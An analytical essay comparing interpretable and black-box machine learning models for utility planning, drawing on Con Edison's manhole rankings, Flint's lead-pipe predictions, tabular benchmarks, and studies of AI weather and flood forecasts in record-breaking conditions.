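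In her 2025 essay, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". They now lead on TabArena, and anyone who relies on her argument has to explain that lead. One possible explanation is that TabArena's averages combine noisy datasets with cleaner ones. Improvability is a relative measure, so cutting an error from 2% to 1% counts as much as cutting it from 40% to 20%, and a few nearly noiseless datasets could account for much of the lead. Cheng and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. When they generate synthetic tables to train their own foundation model, they discard those in which the inputs barely predict the outcome, and they warn that the model may therefore do worse on real data with a weak signal. That warning is relevant to pipe records, in which the signal is weak.

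TabArena's standard tests also mix training and test records at random, whereas a planner always predicts the future from the past. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tests on later periods and on groups missing from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. On BeyondArena, TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 227 Elo points, about half its lead on TabArena. Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, reports that earlier foundation models fell behind well-tuned conventional models on such tests. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but conventional neural networks still lead on the full set of later-period tests. BeyondArena's rankings don't include an EBM, so they don't show how a readable additive model would compare.

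Neither benchmark ranks a short rule list or a small decision tree. The nearest evidence is indirect. Boosted trees slightly outperformed EBM on TabArena, and EBM slightly outperformed small trees in Billa's classification tests. The two comparisons used different datasets and measures, so the gaps cannot simply be added. A utility that accepts an additive model would probably lose little accuracy relative to boosted trees, but these benchmarks do not show how much it would lose if it insisted on three rules.

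### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Rudin's argument poses a problem for its supporters because, if many models are about equally accurate, they can select different pipes for inspection, and for different reasons. Breiman raised this in 2001 as an objection to simple statistical models. He imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual checks, and reach "different pictures of nature's mechanism".

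Suppose another analyst at the invented utility replaces the second of the three rules. The old rule selected narrow cast-iron pipes with a past break, and the new one selects pipes laid before 1940 under main roads. Each rule selects 40 pipes, three of which break, and the two groups don't overlap. Each full list has 100 pipes, 60 of them shared, and catches nine of the 20 breaks. Pipe 417, which lies under a side street, is inspected only under the original list, and the records give no reason to prefer either list. An engineer might conclude from the original list that narrow iron pipes are weak, and from the new one that traffic breaks pipes. Both conclusions could be wrong if, for example, the real cause is poor bedding that happened to be common in both groups.

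In Liyanage and Thayasivam's experiments, a person's sex was the fourth most important input to a standard EBM for predicting income. When they retuned the model with a penalty for treating men and women differently, sex fell to tenth place and the AUC hardly changed, from 0.929 to 0.928. Both models are readable and accurately show how they calculate their predictions, but an engineer who saw only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much the prediction has to depend on sex.

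In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extend the Rashomon set to several types of model at once, so that a linear formula, a tree and a neural network can all belong to it if their losses are close enough. Because they can't train every possible version, their method predicts the losses of untried versions, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and trains the ones that should do most to settle which versions belong to the set. They found that the importance of an input can vary substantially between types of model that perform about equally well, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through only one type.

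The same problem affects black boxes, where it is harder to notice. It still limits how a utility can use a readable rule. A utility can reasonably use the rule about main roads to decide which pipes to inspect, because the rule only has to predict well. Diverting lorries because of the rule would be a mistake unless the utility had separate evidence that traffic causes the breaks. Rudin accepts this distinction and recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on any single model. She values interpretability for other reasons, such as finding errors in the data.

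### Listing all the good trees

A utility can examine all the decision trees that predict nearly as well as the best one, known as the Rashomon set, instead of relying on a single tree. These trees are hard to find because they can be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees up to four questions deep. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Semenova, Rudin and Parr that even a large Rashomon set can be around 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all the models in its class. A tree chosen at random is therefore very unlikely to be in the set, even if the set contains a million trees.

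Their program, PRAXIS, avoids most of the search by making quick estimates. Suppose the best known tree scores 0.12, counting its errors and its size penalty, and the utility accepts any tree that scores at most 3% more, or 0.1236. For each possible first question, PRAXIS uses a fast approximate method to complete the tree on both sides. If splitting on soil leads to branches that score 0.05 and 0.08, the total of 0.13 is over the limit, so the program drops that question. If splitting on material gives 0.060 and 0.061, the total of 0.121 is within the limit, so the program continues. The left branch can now score up to 0.1236 − 0.061 = 0.0626, and PRAXIS looks for every subtree within that limit in the same way. When it finds a better right branch, it raises the limit for the left one and searches again.

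The quick estimates can be too pessimistic, so PRAXIS may drop a question that leads to a good tree. On each of the 22 datasets for which Heile and colleagues had the complete list of good trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of those trees on average. It took 35 seconds on one dataset with 5,000 records and 472 yes-or-no inputs, while an earlier program that finds every good tree took more than 34 hours. It took 40 minutes on a dataset of 11 million records, which is larger than almost any utility's pipe inventory. On two datasets, it found more than a million good trees.

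A million trees are too many to read, but a computer can filter them by criteria the utility did not include in the original search. Engineers can drop every tree that relies on a doubtful soil map, keep only trees in which risk rises with corrosion, or find the tree whose inputs cost the least to keep up to date. If no tree within the accuracy margin passes a filter, meeting that requirement reduces accuracy, and engineers can calculate by how much by widening the margin until a tree passes.

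With the full list, the utility can also calculate what share of the good trees select each pipe for inspection. It could inspect the pipes that nearly all of them select and have engineers review the disputed ones, where local knowledge is most likely to change the decision. In the example with two rule lists, it would inspect the 60 pipes that both lists select, leaving 40 inspections for the 80 disputed pipes. The share is not the probability that a pipe will break, because thousands of trees may differ only in a minor question near the bottom and give the same result for the same reason.

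Heile and colleagues measured speed and completeness, but did not test whether engineers choose better trees when they have the whole set. A utility could also abuse the freedom to choose. To avoid digging up an expensive district, it could search a million equally accurate trees for one that leaves the district out, then present that tree as the result of the data. Writing down the filters before the search, and keeping the full set for anyone who later questions the choice, would make this much harder to hide.

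## Results from New York's power grid, water mains and Flint's lead pipes

Rudin's confidence in interpretable models comes largely from one infrastructure project. In 2007 she began working with New York's electricity company to predict manhole fires and explosions, and found that complicated models did no better than simple ones. A decade later, researchers in Flint, Michigan, found that boosted trees were clearly better than a simple formula at locating lead pipes. When the city stopped using boosted trees for a time, its crews found far less lead.

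### The records behind New York's manhole ranking

Electricity in New York runs from substations through about 1,000 high-voltage cables called feeders, then through transformers to a low-voltage network under every street. Workers reach the low-voltage cables through manholes. The insulation on these cables breaks down over the years, and when it ignites, a manhole can smoke, burn or explode. Con Edison, the city's electricity company, suspected in the late 1990s that its old records could help predict failures, and in 2004 it began testing this with Columbia University. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues (2012) describe the work in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*.

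Nobody had kept the records for this purpose. The main list of cables came from the accounting department, and at first only about half of its entries matched a known manhole. The team raised the share to three-quarters by unifying the spellings, allowing for clerks who had entered a neighbouring block's code, and using the fact that main cables are short to choose between possible matches. But about 5% of the matches implied cables too long to be real, so the team had to check its work again. Dispatchers had recorded past trouble in tickets typed during emergencies, and they wrote "service box", a type of manhole, in at least 38 ways. Each ticket also had a code for the kind of trouble, but the free text was a better guide to how serious an event was, because the codes disagreed with engineers' judgement.

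Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014), in *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, recall that the Columbia researchers could not read the tickets at first and did not trust them. Steve Ierome, an experienced Con Edison engineer, thought the tickets mattered because a manhole with past trouble, even minor trouble, was likely to have more. Past events did become some of the most useful inputs, along with the number and age of the cables. Ierome proposed this before there was any model to read, so at least part of the engineers' contribution did not depend on the model's form.

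### How the ranking works

The team first tried to predict events within 60 days, found the records too crude for that, and settled on a year. To rank manholes for 2010, they would take each manhole's history up to the end of 2008, learn which features preceded serious events in 2009, and apply the result to histories that ran to the end of 2009. Each manhole x got a score

f(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …

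where the x's are inputs, such as the number of past serious events or of main cables, and the λ's are weights. An algorithm of Rudin's called the P-Norm Push chose the weights that minimised

Σₖ [ Σᵢ e^(−(f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ))) ]ᵖ

where i runs over the manholes that had a serious event and k over those that did not.

Suppose the model gives scores of 3 and 1 to two manholes that had events, and scores of 2 and 0 to two sound ones. For the sound manhole that scored 2, the inner sum is e^(−1) + e^(1) = 3.09, which is high because this manhole ranks above one that had an event. For the other sound manhole, the sum is e^(−3) + e^(−1) = 0.42. With p = 1, the higher-scoring sound manhole accounts for 88% of the total penalty. With p = 4, it accounts for more than 99.9%, so the algorithm focuses on moving sound manholes down from the top of the list, where inspectors will start.

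An engineer can look up how much one more past event adds to a manhole's score. But the team developed hundreds of inputs for this model, too many to take in together, even if Rudin later described the team's most accurate models as sparse. An earlier step was even harder to follow because, by 2014, a separate model with thousands of variables used the tickets to classify which events were serious. Con Edison's engineers had labelled the first examples by hand, but nobody could have read that model in full, and the ranking model was trained on its classifications.

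### Blind tests in the Bronx and on the feeders

Con Edison ran the main test of the manhole ranking. The researchers ranked the 27,212 manholes in the Bronx using a database that had only partial data for 2008 and none for 2009, and the company compared the ranking with the fires and explosions of 2009. The top 10% of the list (2,721 manholes) included 8 of the 18 manholes that had a serious event, or 44%. The top 20% included 10 of the 18.

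A random order would put about two of the 18 events in the top tenth, and would put eight or more there only about once in 6,000 tries. The ranking therefore works, but with so few events, the true capture rate for the top tenth could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%. The second tenth of the list had two events, about what chance would give.

New York State requires Con Edison to inspect every manhole at least once every five years, or about a fifth of them each year. If the company had followed the ranked list in the Bronx, a year's inspections would have covered 10 of the 18 manholes that had serious events, instead of three or four. Even in the top tenth of the list, crews would have opened about 340 manholes for each one that later had a serious event.

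A model with a capture rate of 50% would have caught one more of the 18, so the test was far too small to distinguish a readable model from a slightly better black box. Rudin and colleagues also report the Bronx result for only one ranking.

Feeders fail much more often, a few on a typical day, so there is more data to learn from. The feeder model was again a weighted sum, with about 300 inputs. In 2005, fewer than 30% of failures were on the 15% of feeders it ranked worst. By 2008 the figure was 60%, and fewer than 1% of failures were on the quarter it ranked best.

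From July 2008 the system fitted a new feeder model every four hours, because failure patterns shift as crews make repairs and the weather changes. Each model was readable in principle, but nobody can review 300 weights six times a day. Control-room staff used the ranking to see which feeder was likely to fail next when others were already down, a use closer to real-time control than to planning. For planners, the team built a prototype that compared ways to spend a repair budget. It estimated, for example, that replacing 34 of the weakest cable sections on one Brooklyn feeder for $650,000 would lengthen the average time between failures from 140 to 192 days.

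### How much the readable models contributed

Rudin writes that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed version of the New York data. In her 2025 essay, she adds that boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression on the manhole data. This agrees with the theory that noisy records favour simple models.

She doesn't say what the 1% measures. Her team called accuracy the wrong measure for rare events and judged its models by their rankings, so the 1% is presumably a difference in ranking quality.

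Rudin attributes the larger gains to repairing the data. One of the 2012 paper's two examples of data that could mislead a model involves neutral cables, which normally carry no current. After a serious event, crews often replaced cables and added more neutral ones. The cable records describe the network as it is now, so a high share of neutral cables indicates that a manhole has already had a serious event. A model that used this input would be detecting past events instead of predicting future ones. In a weighted sum, a large weight on neutral cables would look odd to an engineer, who could then work out the reason. Boosted trees could rely on the same input without anyone seeing it in the model, although a SHAP ranking would probably have shown it.

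In the other example, the records mixed the dates of events with the dates on which somebody entered them, and some entries confused time zones. Consequences of a failure therefore seemed to come before it, and a few models made perfect predictions because they had learned to detect failures that were already under way. Perfect predictions are suspicious even to someone who hasn't examined the model. A smaller error of this kind, one that raised the capture rate by a few points, would be much harder to notice, and seeing which inputs the model used would help.

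Rudin and colleagues do not say how they noticed either problem. The project also had no second team using a black-box model for comparison. Rudin, the best-known advocate of interpretable models, helped run the project and wrote up its results. Her account is evidence that interpretable models were good enough for New York's data, but weaker evidence that they caused the data to improve.

She and her co-authors expected the choice of algorithm to become important. They wrote in 2012 that methods designed for ranking could have a substantial advantage once utilities collect cleaner data automatically.

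The team later made the short-term predictions that had been impossible at the start. In *Reactive Point Processes*, Ertekin, Rudin and McCormick (2015) model a manhole's risk as a baseline that jumps after each event and falls after each inspection, with both effects fading over time. With the values they fitted to Manhattan's records, the risk is about nine and a half times the baseline immediately after a first event, about six times after four weeks, and 1.7 times after three months. An engineer can compare that curve with experience. Ertekin and colleagues credit years of work on the data with making these predictions possible, but the model was also new, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

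### What convinced the engineers

Many Con Edison engineers did not think at first that anyone could predict manhole fires. In a 2014 account, Rudin and colleagues wrote that black boxes are "not useful nor convincing" for data this complex, and that both the scientists and the engineers had to be able to verify every step.

Much of that checking used a tool that engineers nicknamed the "report card", which Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009) presented in *Report cards for manholes*. It printed everything in the database about one manhole. A card for a service box in Chinatown lists 14 tickets between 1996 and 2009, and the box itself was the source of the trouble in ten of them. It also lists five inspections, and cables installed between 1931 and 2004. Before the tool existed, compiling such a history took days, and the result was incomplete.

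An engineer who sees that card doesn't need a formula to agree that somebody should inspect the box. A utility could print the same kind of card for pipe 417 and put it next to a score from boosted trees. The engineers seem to have trusted the New York ranking because their own company ran blind tests of it and because they could check the case histories. Both would also be possible with a black box. With the weighted sum, an engineer could also see how the history on the card became the score.

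Con Edison could not run a controlled experiment to test whether the programme prevented fires, because it has to keep maintaining the whole grid, so the researchers compared similar manholes. Among the 5,000 that the model ranked as most vulnerable, those that had urgent repairs later had about 25% fewer events. In manholes fitted with vented covers, which let gas escape, the yearly chance of a serious event was 1.58% before the covers were fitted and 0.74% after. If the company tended to fit vents after a bad year, part of that fall would have happened anyway.

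Con Edison used to apply high voltage to feeders so that weak parts would fail at a convenient time. The same kind of comparison showed that feeders given the direct-current version of this test did no better afterwards than equally weak feeders that crews had left alone. This finding came from careful use of the records and did not depend on how readable the ranking was.

### Whether a better model would change which water mains a city replaces

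For water mains, a common readable alternative to boosted trees is a survival model, a regression that predicts how long something will last. In the best-known version, the break rate of a pipe of age t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a curve that all pipes share, the x's are inputs and the β's are weights. If corrosive soil has a weight of 0.69, a pipe in such soil breaks at twice the rate of an otherwise identical pipe at every age, because e^0.69 is about 2. The shared curve can have any shape, including the early peak that Laven found.

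A survival model also uses data from pipes that have never broken, which are the majority in most networks. It treats an unbroken 60-year-old pipe as one with a lifespan of more than 60 years. A logistic regression on breaks within three years ignores the difference between a pipe's age so far and its full lifespan. Con Edison's researchers had the same difficulty when they predicted failure rates for feeders. Some feeders had no failures during the three years of records, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether those feeders would last five years or fifty. The basic survival model, like a plain additive model, needs a joint term to let the effect of soil differ between pipe materials. Analysts can also train boosted trees on survival times.

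In the Syracuse test, the boosted trees had a hit rate of 62%, against about 9% for a random choice, but with only 52 blocks on the list, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. A readable model that was five percentage points worse would find 29 or 30 breaks instead of 32, a difference too small for a single three-year test to detect.

The replacement plan would still change by at least two or three blocks, and probably more, since equally accurate models can choose different pipes. But Syracuse also adjusts its list to fit the road repaving schedule, which may well change more blocks than the choice of model does. The gap matters more to a large utility, because five percentage points on a list of 1,500 pipes is 75 pipes that would have broken. The 2025 dissertation on pipe renewal found that researchers often validate their models only internally, so published comparisons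 are a poor guide to whether a utility should expect such a gap.

| Assets | Model | Length of list | Failures on the list | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx manholes | Weighted sum | 10% of manholes | 44% | 4.4 times |
| New York feeders | Weighted sum | 15% of feeders | 60% | 4 times |
| Syracuse water mains | Boosted trees | 1% of blocks | 7% | 7 times |

Syracuse has the highest multiple but the shortest list, and short lists tend to have higher multiples because they include only the most obvious cases. For a tenth of a network's water mains, Laven's multiple was five to six, a little above the Bronx result.

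### Finding lead in Flint

Flint tested its model more directly, because a crew that digs up a pipe learns at once whether the prediction was right. In April 2014 the city changed its water source and failed to treat the new water against corrosion. For nearly two years, lead got into the drinking water from service lines, the pipes that join homes to the mains. State and federal governments then provided more than $125 million to replace the lines. The city did not know which of its 55,893 plots of land had lead pipes. Its records were on more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps.

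In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe how they helped Flint decide where to dig. They trained boosted trees on property data, water tests, old records and the results of each dig to estimate the chance that a home's line contained lead or another hazardous metal. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates by voting precinct. The estimates stayed close to the citywide pattern in precincts with few digs and relied more on a precinct's own results as crews dug at more homes there.

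The first digs were of limited use for training because officials had picked homes where they expected to find lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods. A full excavation cost about $2,500 even when the line was safe. The researchers pressed for a cheaper method, and the city began to use hydrovac trucks, which open a small hole with a water jet and a vacuum hose for as little as $250. The researchers chose the homes for these inspections and included a representative sample of the city.

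On homes kept out of the training data, the boosted trees had an average AUC of 0.939. A random forest scored slightly lower, and logistic regression with a penalty that drops weak inputs did markedly worse. The boosted trees' lead was greatest early on, when there were few digs to learn from. Rudin found the opposite in New York, possibly because lead pipes are a less noisy target than fires or breaks. A line either contains lead or doesn't, and builders on the same street in the same decade probably used similar materials. Under Rudin's own theory, complicated models have more room to do better on such a problem. Abernethy and colleagues reported no results for an additive model or an optimised tree, either of which could have fitted the effects of age and location better than a single weight for each.

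### How close a one-line rule comes

The same paper compares the city's old records with what crews found in the ground. Crews found all-copper service lines at 1,115 of the 1,489 homes that the records listed simply as copper, but at only 398 of the 5,288 homes with any other entry, including "unknown". A city could therefore have used the short rule "dig unless the record lists copper alone".

| | One-line rule | Boosted trees |
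|---|---|---|
| Homes classified correctly | 89% | 92% |
| Hazardous lines found | 93% | 97% |
| Safe lines correctly left alone | 74% | 73% |

The rule's figures cover all the homes in that comparison, while the boosted trees' figures cover the quarter of available homes that the researchers set aside for testing. Officials chose many of the homes in both groups because they expected to find lead, so neither result necessarily holds for the whole city.

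A four-point gap is small on a benchmark but matters in Flint, where the researchers thought that more than 20,000 homes probably had hazardous lines. If the rates above held for 20,000 homes, the rule would leave hazardous lines in the ground at about 1,400 of them, and the boosted trees at about 600. The boosted trees also rank the homes, so crews can start with those most likely to have hazardous lines, while the rule gives thousands of homes the same priority. A city that insisted on a readable model would have had good reason to look for a better one than this rule.

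### How Flint dropped the model and went back to it

Up to September 2017, crews in Flint found a line that needed replacing in 81.2% of their replacement digs. Abernethy and colleagues then simulated the same programme using their method to choose every home, and the hit rate rose to 98.0%. The average cost of a successful replacement fell from $5,818 to $5,196, a saving of about 11%. The simulation used homes that crews had already visited, so the saving is an estimate of what might have been possible had they visited those homes in a better order.

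The 81.2% does not measure the model's accuracy either, because officials often chose homes for reasons other than the model's predictions. For the first 200 replacements, they looked for high lead readings in the water and for households with pregnant women, young children, veterans or elderly people.

In 2018 the city used an outside consulting firm, and only 15% of digs found lead lines, according to BlueConduit, the model developers' company. BlueConduit puts the hit rate for 2016 and 2017 at about 80%, but its summary of an *MLive* report puts the 2017 rate at about 70% (6,228 replacements at 8,833 homes). At the prices in the 2018 paper, one successful replacement costs about $5,600 when 80% of digs find a hazardous line and about $19,000 when 15% do. A court settlement in March 2019 required Flint to return to the model, and the hit rate went back up to about 70%.

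Crews had already replaced thousands of the lines most likely to be hazardous, so some fall in the rate was to be expected by 2018, and the low rate does not by itself show that the city was wrong to drop the model. Figures from 2019 are more informative, because crews dug both on and off the model's priority list that year. BlueConduit reports that they found lead or galvanised steel at 64% of the homes on the list and at 3% of the others. Many hazardous lines remained, and the model could still be used to find them. The year's totals, 1,413 replacements from 3,863 digs, imply that about 45% of the digs were at homes off the list. All these later figures come from people with a commercial interest in the model, though they are simple counts that the city could check against its own records.

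### Opacity, politics and fairness

Officials' treatment of the model in 2016 and 2017 suggests that its opacity was not the main obstacle to its use. They gave the researchers wide freedom to choose which homes to inspect, but the model had much less influence on which homes got new pipes, even though the boosted trees were equally unreadable in both cases. A hydrovac inspection cost about $250 and mostly took place on city land. A replacement cost about $5,000, went through a longer process under the city council, and gave one household a new pipe before its neighbours. Abernethy and colleagues attributed the model's smaller influence on replacements to political and logistical difficulties.

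Officials could also have given a rough explanation of the model in one sentence, since a home's age, value and location mattered most. That might not have satisfied people whose homes the crews passed over. A family told that its house is newer than most still can't be sure that its own pipe isn't lead until someone digs. Flint's residents had particular reason to worry, having drunk contaminated water for nearly two years before the authorities dealt with it properly. A short rule list would pass over many of the same homes and leave their owners with the same complaint.

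Ranking homes by probability also sends crews to some streets long before others. In Flint, low property values raised the predicted risk, so the ranking would often have favoured poorer areas. A council may still want every ward to get a share of the work. A rule layer could guarantee each ward a minimum number of digs and let the model set the order within the ward, and the city could measure how much the guarantee lowered the hit rate.

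A readable model might have helped more when a new firm became involved, because any engineer can apply a page of rules kept in the project files. The Flint model needed people who could keep refitting it with the results of new digs, so it was easier to lose when the people running the programme changed. This is a plausible explanation of what happened in 2018, but the hit rates cannot confirm it.

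Con Edison's ranking raised less of a fairness problem than Flint's because the company has to inspect every manhole within five years, so a low rank only delays an inspection. In Flint, a low rank could mean that nobody ever looked at the pipe. A city that promised to check every home by a fixed date could use a model, whether interpretable or black-box, only to decide the order.

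## How each kind of model performs in conditions outside the records

Con Edison, Syracuse and Flint tested their models on cases much like those in their records. Planners also have to judge whether a substation will cope with heat the city has never had, or whether a culvert can carry a flood larger than any on record. They can't use past cases to test directly which model is most accurate in such conditions, and a model's predictions there depend largely on its form.

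### Predicting faults on a 40°C day

Suppose a utility has records of cable faults on days of up to 35°C. There were about 10 faults a day at 30°C and two more for each extra degree, or about 20 at 35°C. The planners want to know how many to expect at 40°C.

A decision tree might group all days hotter than 33°C and predict their average, 18 faults. It would therefore predict 18 faults at both 40°C and 60°C, whereas a linear model would extend its line and predict 30 at 40°C. Rule lists and points scores with temperature bands behave like the decision tree. So do random forests and boosted trees, because each of their trees predicts a constant value beyond its last split. This is why trees did badly when Billa and colleagues withheld the highest outcomes from training.

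Some neural networks apply a function that flattens at both ends to their sums, so their predictions level off beyond the recorded temperatures. Others use a function made of two straight pieces, and their predictions eventually follow a straight line whose slope may depend on a handful of very hot days. If those days were Sundays, when the cables carried little power, the network could predict fewer faults at 40°C than at 35°C.

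The linear model may also be wrong. If cable insulation breaks down quickly above 38°C, the true number of faults might be 60. But before the heatwave, an engineer who reads the linear model's rule, "two more faults per degree", can ask a cable manufacturer whether it holds at 40°C. The engineer can also see from the tree's rule, "above 33°C: 18 faults", that it predicts the same number of faults for a hot day as for an unprecedented one.

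The utility could also enter 40°C into a black box and look at the prediction, but each query tests only one combination of conditions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *HydroTuring* that six conditions with ten levels each have a million combinations, of which 40 years of daily records can cover at most 1.5%. In a linear or plain additive model, six weights or curves determine the prediction for every combination, and an engineer can check all six.

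### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is the best-tested case, because forecasters learn within days whether they were right. Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air and heat, while AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, a detailed physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counts a record whenever the weather at a place went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that month.

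Over all days in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model HRES. On days of record heat, cold or wind, HRES did better at almost every forecast length, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which a place broke its record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI predictions are implicitly capped near the most extreme weather in the training data. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

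Other researchers replied that the study had compared two different kinds of forecast. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather could develop. Training minimises the AI models' squared error, so each model estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of those outcomes.

In a hypothetical town, for example, July afternoon temperatures are normally distributed, with a mean of 30°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. A simulation of them is typically off by 2°C, too hot as often as too cold. When it predicts 42°C, the actual temperature will probably be lower, because days that hot are so rare that the simulation has more likely overshot. Moving each simulated value a fifth of the way back to 30°C minimizes the average squared error, so 42°C becomes 39.6°C.

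| | Single simulation | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all days | 2.0°C | 1.8°C |
| Typical error on days that reach 42°C | 2.0°C | 2.9°C |
| Mean prediction for days that reach 42°C | 42°C | 39.6°C |
| Mean prediction for days that reach 45°C | 45°C | 42°C |

Both forecasts contain the same information. The average forecast is better overall but worse on the hottest days. Its shortfall grows with the heat, as in the study, even though this forecast has no cap.

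Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme can mislead, so Zhang and colleagues repeated one comparison on cases where both forecasts had predicted values above the record. HRES still did better. But Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, converted the same models' forecasts into probabilities with one statistical method and found that the AI forecasts mostly carried more information about extremes, including records. They fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so their result measures the information in the forecasts, which may be more than a forecaster could extract in advance.

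A more direct solution is to compare forecasts that are probabilities from the start. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that together show the range of possible weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one for 2022. It also tests the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction for its past errors. The last column below shows, for forecasts three days ahead, the reduction in the average squared gap between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome.

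| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

A city that relied on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble would have had no warning from any member for about two in five heat records. Correcting the ensemble's output removed most of this weakness, so the physical equations may matter less here than the correction. The AI ensembles still had a better probability score, which also counts false alarms.

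### How the reference data change the result

Perfect temperature measurements don't exist for every place on Earth, so researchers check forecasts against reconstructions of the weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the European Centre's own forecasts. These contain 795,818 heat records for 2022, while a second reconstruction, ERA5, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 records appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead over the physics-based ensemble and did worse than it on some measures. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles were ahead again, but by less than in the main comparison. There, 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

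Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reran the comparison of single forecasts on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when checked against the other reconstruction. HRES was more accurate on observed wind records whichever data they used. They also tested four AI ensembles, which all beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when checked against ERA5. For winds far beyond the record, only one stayed ahead at every forecast length, and one was worse for wind throughout.

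In the heat forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from places that did not break their record, where it had given a record a lower probability. That is useful because false alarms are expensive, but it isn't evidence that the model better predicted the records that did occur. Only 28 cases in the data went far beyond a heat record, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

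The evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI models fail in conditions outside the records, although wind remains a problem and each of the ensemble studies covers only one year. We can also infer little from it about short rule lists. HRES is not an interpretable model, because nobody can follow its calculation across the whole globe. Its advantage, where it has one, comes from physical laws that apply equally within and beyond the records, and a list of three rules about pipes contains no such laws.

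Weather that sets a local record can also fall within the range of a model's training data if that data covers the whole world. London's hottest afternoon, for example, may resemble an ordinary one in Seville. A utility that trains a model only on data from its own city lacks such examples, so adding data from hotter cities could help it more than changing the type of model.

### Floods rarer than any in the training data

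River forecasting is a closer comparison because some of its models are simple enough to read. HBV, a widely used conceptual model, represents a river basin as a few connected buckets of water, with a simple equation for how fast each one drains. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) compared a version of HBV that has 14 adjustable numbers with a neural network and with a hybrid in which a neural network sets the numbers in the bucket equations. They trained all three on 531 American basins, using only years in which no flood exceeded the size expected once every five years, and tested them on years with bigger floods.

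On a common score for river flow predictions, where 1 is perfect, the neural network reached a median of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV 0.64. The neural network's lead disappeared in floods rarer than one in 100 years, where all three models missed the peak by close to 60%. A planner would therefore have gained no accuracy in the floods that matter most by choosing the neural network for its overall score or HBV for its readability.

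They failed for different reasons. The neural network's last step is a weighted sum,

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈

where the w's and b are fixed after training and each h is a signal that always lies between −1 and 1. The flow can therefore never exceed b plus the sizes of all the w's, however much rain falls. For this network the ceiling was 83.9 mm a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole basin. Of the ten basins with the worst errors in a cluster in the Pacific Northwest, seven had floods above it.

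HBV has no upper limit on the flow it can predict, because it accounts for all the water that enters its storage buckets. But all the rain has to pass through these buckets, which drain gradually, so HBV predicts a low, drawn-out flood when a cloudburst would really run straight off dry ground. A hydrologist can see from the equations that the fast route is missing. Anyone who knew to add up the neural network's weights could also have found its upper limit in advance, although the sum doesn't show how to remove that limit.

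Acuña Espinoza and colleagues made the ceiling problem worse by withholding the big floods from training. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) included them, training a network on Swiss rivers with flows of up to 183 mm a day. Its ceiling was still 73 mm a day, too low to reproduce the largest floods in its training data. They then gave it the extreme rainfall that engineers use to size infrastructure. As the rain increased, the network predicted that a smaller share of it would reach the river, but a hybrid model did not. On ordinary test years the network performed better, with a median score of 0.84 against the hybrid's 0.79. A larger network or more varied training data reduced the problem but did not reliably solve it.

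A model that is missing a process is easier to repair. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid model with HBV-style equations and added a fast runoff route for rain that falls faster than soil can absorb it. Errors in flood peaks fell for floods of every rarity, but the overall score rose only from 0.706 to 0.710, so anyone judging by that score alone would have seen little reason to include the change.

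For floods rarer than one in 100 years, the finished hybrid model's typical peak error was about 39%, compared with 59% for a neural network with a slightly better overall score. The two used different rainfall data, which may explain part of the gap. The hybrid is only partly readable, because a neural network sets the numbers in its equations.

Li and colleagues tested 32 river and water models on invented weather, using 37 checks of whether the models obey physical laws. In one check, they scaled the largest storm up to ten times its size. A published flood-forecasting network predicted that only 7% of the added rain would reach the river, although the soil could not have held the rest. The error may be partly because the invented basin was unlike the network's training data, but an unprecedented storm would also differ from that data.

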